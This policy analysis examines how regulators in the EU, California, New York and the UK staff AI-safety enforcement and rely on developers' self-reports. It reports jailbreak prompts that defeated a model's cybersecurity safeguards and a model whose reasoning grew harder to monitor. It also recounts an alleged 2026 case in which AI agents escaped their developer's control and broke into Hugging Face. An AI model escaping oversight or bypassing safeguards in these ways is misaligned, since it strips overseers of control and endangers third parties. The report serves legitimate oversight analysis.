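Published figures for the safety unit, which the Commission calls A3, range from 36 to more than 40. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the figure of 36 on 28 July. A few days later, the Croatian news site tportal gave 37, citing a Politico report. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In late September, the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

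Arrivals and departures, or different ways of counting temporary staff, could explain differences this small. The official's figure of 38 is probably the best for late July because it came with a breakdown of the rest of the office. The regulation and compliance unit had 34 people, and the whole AI Office had 145 in six teams. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two units together, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures for them.

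When AP reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office with another 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, the Commission had only proposed the posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares. The recruitment notice, which closed on 8 September, describes about 40 contract posts over the course of 2027 that may be postponed or cancelled. These are probably the same posts, with the number rounded.

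The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the 2027 budget before the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. Even if they fund every post, these recruits will miss the first five months of enforcement.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Safety unit, late July 2026 | 38 |
| Regulation and compliance unit, late July 2026 | 34 |
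| Both units together | 72 |
| Both units at the end of 2027, if the EU funds about 40 posts, fills them all and nobody leaves | About 112 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for supervisory staff by 2030 | 160 |
| Axel Voss's minimum for the two units | 200 |

The last two rows show how many staff outside critics think the work needs. The policy organisation Pour Demain argues that the AI Office should have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Christoph. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for 200 in December 2024. Neither figure is based on a law or an agreed standard for how many people it takes to supervise a developer. Pour Demain's "supervisory staff" also may not correspond exactly to the staff of the two units.

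Fewer than 72 people check compliance, because the two units also write guidance, develop test methods and follow the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned, which is a reason for caution about the 2027 recruitment. Around September 2025, it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but seven months after the deadline it had 145.

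### Why recruitment has been slow

The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024, when the Commission set up the AI Office, until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment, which became public in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole AI Office, ran the unit in the meantime and had five others to oversee. This period included the negotiations over the Code of Practice and the first months in which the rules for models applied.

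Delescluse has worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming prices and EU research funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. His lack of experience matters less if his staff have it, and some do. Simon Möller came from Google, Jan Brauner from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Commission does not name most of its junior officials, so outsiders can't assess the whole team.

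Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the pay would be good in almost any other sector. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave managers little room to narrow the gap.

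The hiring procedure drives away some candidates who would accept the pay. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that applicants had taken other jobs while waiting months for an answer. Applicants for the 2027 posts must register in an EU recruitment database and pass a standard test for contract staff. Those hired start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years at most.

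That limit could hamper investigations, since the Commission may take five years or more to impose a fine. An engineer who joined and examined a breach in 2027 might have to leave before the courts finished with the case. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has called for secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

Only EU citizens can apply for the 2027 posts. This excludes most of the staff of American and British laboratories, and many of the Europeans who qualify have already moved abroad or settled in cities such as London and Paris. The Commission also faces pressure to balance nationalities among its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought that for the AI Office this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a formal rule. If he is right, the Commission could relax it without changing any law.

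Most of these accounts of pay and procedure date from 2025. The notice for 2027 shows that the citizenship rule and the short contracts remain, but it gives no salaries.

### Budget, outside contracts and the scientific panel

The AI Office had €46.5 million in funding, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Transformer compares this with the £100 million the UK institute had at its launch. The comparison is rough because a launch sum may cover several years. Still, the difference helps explain why the British body could grow faster, although the AI Office has far more legal duties.

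Regulators can also pay for outside help. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can build or run tests, and the Commission's pay scales and citizenship rule do not apply to their employees. Officials still need enough expertise to judge the quality of the contractors' work.

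The AI Office may have few contractors to choose from. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own staff. Many of these evaluators also work for the developers. If the office spent more on contracts, it could end up paying more for the same few teams.

The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel's expertise. The panel has 60 independent members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). FCT's *Call experts for the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel* describes a call for members with experience in model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk.

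The panel's sixty experts outnumber the entire safety unit, but their role is advisory and they generally have other jobs. If each gave ten working days a year, together they would do about as much work as three full-time officials. Their range of expertise is more useful than the extra labour. A small unit can't employ a leading specialist in every subject, and a day with the right virologist could help it more than another permanent generalist. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers, which excludes some of the people who know the developers' systems best.

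The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant a year later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission's technology department. According to Pisonero Hernández, Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, its hacking-capable model. Some of the first European officials to examine the model may therefore work outside the AI Office.

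### The American states

The people who enforce SB 53 are harder to count because California split the work among existing departments instead of creating a dedicated regulator. SB 53 appropriates no money for enforcement, so each department has to pay for the work out of its budget or ask the legislature for more.

Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, mainly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose analysts should be able to understand a report of stolen model weights, but a report that a model deceived its testers would be much further from their usual work.

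The Attorney General's office has lawyers with experience of suing large technology companies, and it can hire expert witnesses. This may be enough for a single case. If a former employee claimed that a developer had skipped a promised test, the state could pay two or three specialists to read the records and testify, without employing them year-round.

Hiring experts for each case works less well for noticing breaches. Somebody has to read the frameworks and transparency reports as they come out, compare them with earlier versions and recognise when a developer has quietly replaced a difficult test with an easy one. Lawyers can find a change in the wording but may not see that it matters.

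New York has chosen a more permanent arrangement by placing an office for frontier developers in DFS, its financial regulator. DFS knows little about training AI models, but it has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017. It should find a developer's access controls more familiar than the developer's biological-risk tests.

DFS has also built expertise in an unfamiliar industry before. It began licensing cryptocurrency companies in 2015, and in 2022 the state allowed it to charge them for the cost of supervising them. A similar charge could fund a small AI office. Twenty specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year. Split among five large developers, that is $1 million each, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue, since a large developer by definition has revenue above $500 million. Civil service pay grades could still prevent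 the office from offering the salaries specialists would expect.

### Expertise without enforcement powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has the largest government team studying the risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. A year later, the EU AI Office's safety unit had fewer people in total than AISI had technical staff.

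AISI avoided several of the AI Office's difficulties. The British government set it up outside much of the usual bureaucracy and let it pay more than typical civil service rates. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. In the November 2026 Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

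AISI does not enforce the EU or state laws, and the UK has no equivalent law. Developers give it access by agreement. This has let AISI concentrate on testing models while the AI Office wrote guidance, negotiated a code and answered to 27 governments. Their different jobs explain some of the difference in technical strength.

The AI Office could ask AISI for help, such as sharing its test methods or helping to design an evaluation. Test results would be harder to share than methods, because a developer that let AISI test a model voluntarily might stop doing so if the findings were used in a European case against it. AISI would have to weigh the AI Office's enforcement needs against its own access to models.

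In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and has no power to enforce the state laws. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The UK institute's initial funding was more than ten times that amount.

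California or New York might want CAISI's help in judging a biological-risk test, but politics makes this unlikely for now. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws told that department to identify the ones it considered onerous. A state that asked CAISI for an expert witness could be asking a department that wants its law struck down. The states could more realistically get help from universities, private evaluators and former laboratory employees.

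### A comparison with nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a mature safety regulator, has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, across more than 50 sites. They have an office on site, walk through the plant, read the operators' logs, watch tests and attend meetings. Federal rules require the company to give inspectors immediate access and forbid its employees to announce that one has arrived.

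In staff per company alone, the AI Office does not compare badly. Its safety unit has about two and a half people per developer if the Office supervises 15 developers of models with systemic risk, and almost four if it supervises ten.

The ratio makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is, though. Resident inspectors spend most of their time on one plant, and they can call on specialists in the NRC's regional offices and headquarters, where most of its more than 2,000 employees work. The AI Office's 38 people include managers and must also do all the specialist work. An NRC inspector can also compare a pump's test result with a limit in the plant's licence. AI models seldom have such limits, so the AI Office's staff must help work out what result would be acceptable before they can say whether a developer achieved it.

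Where inspectors work matters more than how many there are. Two resident inspectors for each of 15 developers would be 30 people, fewer than the Commission hopes to hire in 2027. But even if the AI Office had the money, it could not station inspectors on site as the NRC does, because it has no express power to enter model developers' premises. New recruits in Brussels would still have to request logs that a resident inspector could read on site.

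A resident inspector would also have a harder job in some respects at an AI company than at a nuclear reactor. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a developer can train a model in several data centres, alter it overnight and use it internally before the inspector has finished reviewing the previous version. Two inspectors based at an office in San Francisco could attend the meeting at which managers approve a release, but they could not watch everything the company's computers do.

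### Do the numbers decide it?

Critics of the AI Office often treat its small size as proof that it can't do its job. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needs. A simple estimate shows which parts of the work the office can't do.

If 15 developers each release four significant models or updates a year, and the safety unit's 38 people each work 210 days a year, the unit has about 130 working days for each release. If other duties take up half of that time, about 65 days remain, enough for a team of five to spend 13 days on each release. The team could read the safety documentation closely, send precise questions and perhaps rerun one important test if the set-up was simple. They could not repeat the developer's whole testing programme, let alone follow the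 training run that produced the model.

Touzet argues that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If half of the available time went to four companies, each would get about 500 working days a year, equivalent to more than two full-time officials. That is enough to scrutinise some claims seriously. However, a less prominent developer would receive little attention, and it might have the weakest safeguards.

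Outside experts can add to these staff numbers, but only for tasks that somebody can define in advance. A contractor can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but can't easily decide which of a developer's 40 claims to test, remember that last year's report used a different threshold, or take responsibility for a finding that could lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The regulator needs permanent staff for that work, though perhaps not many. Ten people who have run frontier evaluations themselves could probably direct a good deal of outside work that even a hundred generalists might struggle to judge.

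The mix of professions among the 2027 recruits matters at least as much as their number. The recruitment notice does not specify how many of the 40 or so posts are for technologists, lawyers, operations staff or paralegals. If most go to lawyers, the AI Office will be able to run more cases at once but will be only slightly better able to check developers' claims about their models.

According to Uuk, Voss has also criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such fast-changing developments. More staff would not automatically fix that, because an engineer could find a discrepancy within a week and still wait a month for internal approval to request the missing file.

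Uuk reports that the open letter from The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups in November 2026 asked the EU to build capacity to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored in evaluations. Better staffing would help most with checking evaluation results, because officials with enough skill and access to a model can repeat an evaluation and compare the scores. To check how much computing power went into a model, they would need records from the developer or from the company that runs its data centres. An Article 91 request can go only to the model's provider, and some of the largest developers own their data centres, so even a much bigger AI Office might have only the developer's own figures to examine.

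## Reliance on what developers say about themselves

Regulators have so few staff of their own that they learn most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. When a company reports that "this model does not cross our biological-risk threshold", it has usually chosen the threshold, run the test, decided which results count and written the summary itself.

### From the test to the summary

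One example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, the level at which its published Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards. A company that wanted to say its model fell below the threshold would go through the same steps.

OpenAI first had to decide what score would be worrying. For one test, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and set three questions on each about mistakes that would spoil the result. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 independent experts with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. That is roughly the third-best score, so recruiting a few stronger or weaker experts could have changed it. If OpenAI had used the median score instead, models would have crossed the threshold sooner.

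The choice of test matters as much. On 108 questions about common laboratory procedures, every model that OpenAI compared scored below the median expert's 42%. On 350 virology questions from an outside group, SecureBio, every model scored above the median expert's 22.1%. OpenAI published both results, but a company that published only one could truthfully tell the public that its model is worse than a typical expert at this work, or that it is better.

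Models sometimes refuse to answer dangerous questions, and the company has to decide how to score a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly. It scores 49% if refusals count as failures and 79% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a model's reluctance to help does not hide what it can do. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that OpenAI did the same for its later model GPT-6 Astra. She considers the choice defensible but points out that it is a judgment about which error to prefer, and that the Astra report does not distinguish it from a technical step.

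OpenAI's managers then had to decide what the scores meant, because passing all three of the company's cybersecurity tests is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership had reviewed the results of earlier models and concluded that none reached High in cybersecurity. They judged GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, to be stronger than its predecessors but not consistent enough.

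Developers probably face the most commercial pressure when deciding whether their systems have crossed a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Under the framework at the time, crossing certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky added that he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

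Outsiders tested parts of GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a prompt that could defeat the model's cybersecurity safeguards, though the prompt might need many attempts to work. In a separate exercise on earlier versions of the model, testers found six prompts that got past the safeguards on every example OpenAI supplied. OpenAI decided that these six prompts were not a reason to delay the release. The public knows about these results because OpenAI included them in its own report.

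| Step | Who took it for GPT-5.3-Codex's biology tests | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold | OpenAI, partly from the scores of experts it recruited | The reasons for the threshold and the experts' individual scores |
| Writing the questions | OpenAI and outside scientists | The questions, many of them unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers |
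| Running the test | OpenAI | The model's raw answers, the version tested and the tools it had |
| Interpreting the results | OpenAI's staff and leadership | Records of the discussion, including any disagreement |
| Writing the summary | OpenAI | The full results, including any left out |

### What Brussels and Sacramento receive

Companies that signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk when they release it. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should therefore see more of the company's reasoning than the public does in a system card.

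Providers still write the argument that their models' risks are acceptable. Martino Lena notes that the Code requires them to justify their criteria for accepting a given level of risk, but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. An official who doubts a Model Report can ask for the underlying records under Article 91.

In California, the public receives the framework and the transparency reports. A developer can include the transparency report in a longer document, such as a system card like OpenAI's. The developer must summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but does not have to publish the raw data.

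A company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, and the model might evade the company's controls during that time. SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" they make of risks from such internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. A developer that finished an assessment in January might therefore report it in April, after it had replaced the model.

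The law does not specify what the summary must contain or give Cal OES an express right to see the full assessment. A developer that did no assessments would have nothing to summarise, although it would probably be breaking its framework.

California exempts these summaries from its public records law and requires Cal OES to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. This confidentiality has a sensible purpose, since a description of how a model might escape could help an attacker, but it prevents journalists and researchers from comparing the summaries with what the company says in public. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. It is unclear how the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a misleading summary, would learn of one.

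### The case for starting with self-reports

Even a regulator that distrusts developers has good reasons to start with their own accounts. The developer knows which tests it ran, which ones failed and which results surprised its engineers, while an inspector without that information might need months to learn what to ask. A written claim also gives the inspector something definite to check. If a company reports that it tested the final version of a model with its safeguards switched off, the inspector can check that claim against the test logs.

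*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that outsiders know too little about how companies build and test frontier models, and that greater transparency would give policymakers the evidence to make better rules. One of its historical warnings was the tobacco industry, where companies knew far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. The report was written by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Governor Gavin Newsom had called for the group's work after he vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024.

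The working group recommended combining developers' disclosures with independent assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, an approach it called "trust but verify". The legislature praised the group's principles in the opening findings of SB 53 and adopted much of its advice, but it did not require independent assessment and only required developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

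Publishing a safety framework also has legal consequences. Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment, but the California Attorney General can now sue a large developer for it. SB 53's ban on false statements also extends beyond the documents the law requires, so a false claim in a blog post or an interview could breach it. A developer that skips a promised test therefore risks a second violation if it tells the public that it followed its framework.

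Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best ones. She agrees that policymakers should probably not write technical standards, but she objects to letting the companies that must follow the standards write them.

### Companies that write their own standards

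A developer can describe its conduct truthfully and still tell a regulator little, because the developer chooses the terms of the description. Martino Lena gives another example from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. It treated the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, as the main safeguard. Better measurement could show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide how much loss of monitoring ability was acceptable.

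She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make such choices. Each company would have to explain its position at every point. Officials could then compare companies and identify consistent outliers, but they would still need other evidence to tell whether the explanations were true.

Gallagher's examples suggest that developers can also find ways around standards they have set themselves. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release today could breach it unless the framework contained an exception for coding models.

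In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises to run a new evaluation when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluation of the earlier model applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Google's internal records could settle the question, but outsiders cannot confirm her inference or Google's account of the extra tests.

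Anthropic kept its more detailed promises out of the binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

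Anthropic's decision to keep a binding document apart from a more ambitious one points to a weakness in the argument that publication turns promises into law, though the company may have had an ordinary legal reason for it. A company that promises more gives the Attorney General more to sue over, so SB 53 gives every developer a reason to promise less. Developers can also weaken their frameworks later. They must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not say what would justify a change.

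Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises and wants stricter rules. Her examples do not show how common such conduct is. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scoring 16 companies on their disclosures about promises made in 2023 and 2024. The average company earned little more than half of the available points, and most scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero could mean poor security or good security that the company did not disclose.

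The signatories of the November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have a similar worry. According to Uuk, they object that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' "self-declarations". The Commission can already test those declarations, but it has made little public use of its powers, which is more of a problem than the law itself.

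### What a company gains and risks by breaking the rules

In the standard economic account of law enforcement, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

detection probability × penalty > gain from the breach.

A frontier developer could gain by skipping an expensive safeguard or releasing a model earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI said that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company that takes in $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day in revenue. If a new model increased that by a tenth, releasing it nine days early would bring in about $50 million.

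A $1 million penalty cannot deter a company from a violation that would gain it $50 million, even if the regulator is certain to catch it. The maximum European fine for the same company, $600 million, would deter it if the chance of being caught exceeded about 8%.

| What the company loses if caught | Detection probability needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53 | No probability is high enough |
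| $1 million and the whole $50 million gain | 98% |
| $60 million, a tenth of the maximum European fine | 83% |
| $600 million, the maximum European fine | 8% |

The European figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the Commission may impose less than the maximum fine and may lose some cases. If it could prove only half the breaches it detected, it would have to detect about 17% of all breaches to deter this company, even with the maximum fine.

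SB 53's penalty is better compared with the gain from a particular breach than with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, the comparison Gallagher uses to call it a weak deterrent. A company that saved $200,000 by neglecting its paperwork would have reason to fear a $1 million penalty if the chance of detection were above 20%. SB 53's penalty is probably large enough to make companies publish their documents, but too small to make them delay a valuable model.

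A developer that skipped several tests and made several false statements could owe several million dollars. Even if every violation were certain to be detected, it would take more than 50 of them for the penalties to outweigh a gain of $50 million. Defenders of the law can reply that the penalty is only part of the cost.

Other California laws can lead to larger penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under that law and a related one on false advertising. A penalty of that size would deter the company in the example if the chance of detection exceeded about 17%.

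A judge can also order a company to change how it works, which might delay a model by months. Customers such as banks may leave a developer that misled them, and engineers may resign. Together, these consequences could harm a developer more than any fine, and managers who care about safety may comply without any threat. But a court order or a loss of customers can follow only after someone discovers the breach. These consequences increase the penalty for a breach without making detection more likely.

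### Why a company would report itself

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell applied this reasoning to offenders who can turn themselves in. In their model, someone who has broken a rule can confess and pay a fixed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. Confessing is the better choice if the fixed penalty is smaller than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

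If the penalty for a concealed breach is $10 million and the chance of detection is 10%, a company that stays silent loses $1 million on average. The state can therefore persuade it to confess by charging slightly less than $1 million for a confessed breach. The rule deters about as well as before, because a company that breaks it still expects to lose about $1 million. But the state saves the money it would have spent on catching companies that confess, and those companies no longer risk a large fine.

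This arrangement depends on independent detection. If the detection probability in this example fell to 1%, the state could charge no more than $100,000 for a confession. If it fell to zero, any charge would make silence cheaper. Self-reporting can make a small inspectorate more effective, but companies have little financial reason to report honestly without an inspectorate or some other source of detection.

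SB 53 does not explicitly reduce penalties for developers that confess. If the chance of detection is 10%, hiding one violation costs a developer at most $100,000 in penalties on average. Confessing could easily cost more than that in legal fees alone, and could also bring bad publicity. Under the maximum European fine, hiding a violation would cost the $20 billion company $60 million on average, so the Commission has much more room to reward a confession.

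Under EU competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape its fine entirely, which gives each member a reason to confess before another does. The AI Act has no equivalent, and a developer that skips a safety test usually has no partners who might confess first. The people most likely to expose the developer are its employees and contractors.

### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

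Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating triggers safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

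OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

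The company also conceded in the card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models use a computer's command line. It was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but it admitted that this would not adequately safeguard against the risks of internal deployment because the monitoring was not in real time. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required the safeguards at all.

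Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked this ability. The group also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

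OpenAI's defence is weakest on timing, because the company explained its reading of the rule in the document that announced the model. But if the original text was ambiguous, a court might accept that OpenAI had acted reasonably. SB 53's good-faith exception would then protect the company's statements about compliance, but the court would still have to decide whether the company had breached the framework.

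The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action over the release since. The episode supports both sides of the argument about self-reports. The Midas Project based its allegation on a comparison of the framework and the system card, which was possible only because OpenAI had published both. But nobody outside the company could test the claim about autonomy that OpenAI relied on in its defence.

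### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, and paused some internal work on it.

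OpenAI then asked California to require more than reports. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it wanted SB 53 to set stronger cybersecurity requirements and make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a firm that sells AI control systems, said the new rules might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find it harder to afford compliance.

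California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and issued OpenAI a subpoena around the end of that month, as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Bonta filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about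 the attack. If so, then unlike the offenders Kaplow and Shavell describe, who know what they have done, OpenAI could not have reported the escape earlier, however honest it was.

The investigation also tested how much a regulator can learn by asking the developer. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. The Attorney General's office says it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

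OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI lab faced the same challenge and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

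The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. These laws likely appeal to the state partly because they offer stronger remedies. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million per violation. The state might also use the lawsuit to obtain test records that OpenAI did not hand over in response to the subpoenas.

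## Incident reports

Frontier AI laws require developers to report certain failures to the authorities without being asked. This suits a small regulator because the developers look for the failures themselves. But a report arrives only if someone at the company notices a failure, decides that it meets the legal definition and submits the report. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, it was doubtful whether California's law required either company to report anything.

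### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the full text of the law, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
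- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a company's best model, the company would probably not have to tell Cal OES unless the theft led to someone's injury. The wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers a theft of weights that causes only loss of property, but it helps determine which employees the law protects and does not extend the developer's duty to report.

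The second kind of incident has an even higher bar. The law does not state how much harm must result before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". The more natural reading is that the harm must reach the catastrophic threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, though a lawyer could argue that less is enough. The authorities would hardly need a developer's report to learn of harm on that scale.

Only the fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but it requires deception. A developer that discovers an alarming ability in a routine test therefore has no incident to report, though its framework should address the risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not require companies to tell Cal OES even about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

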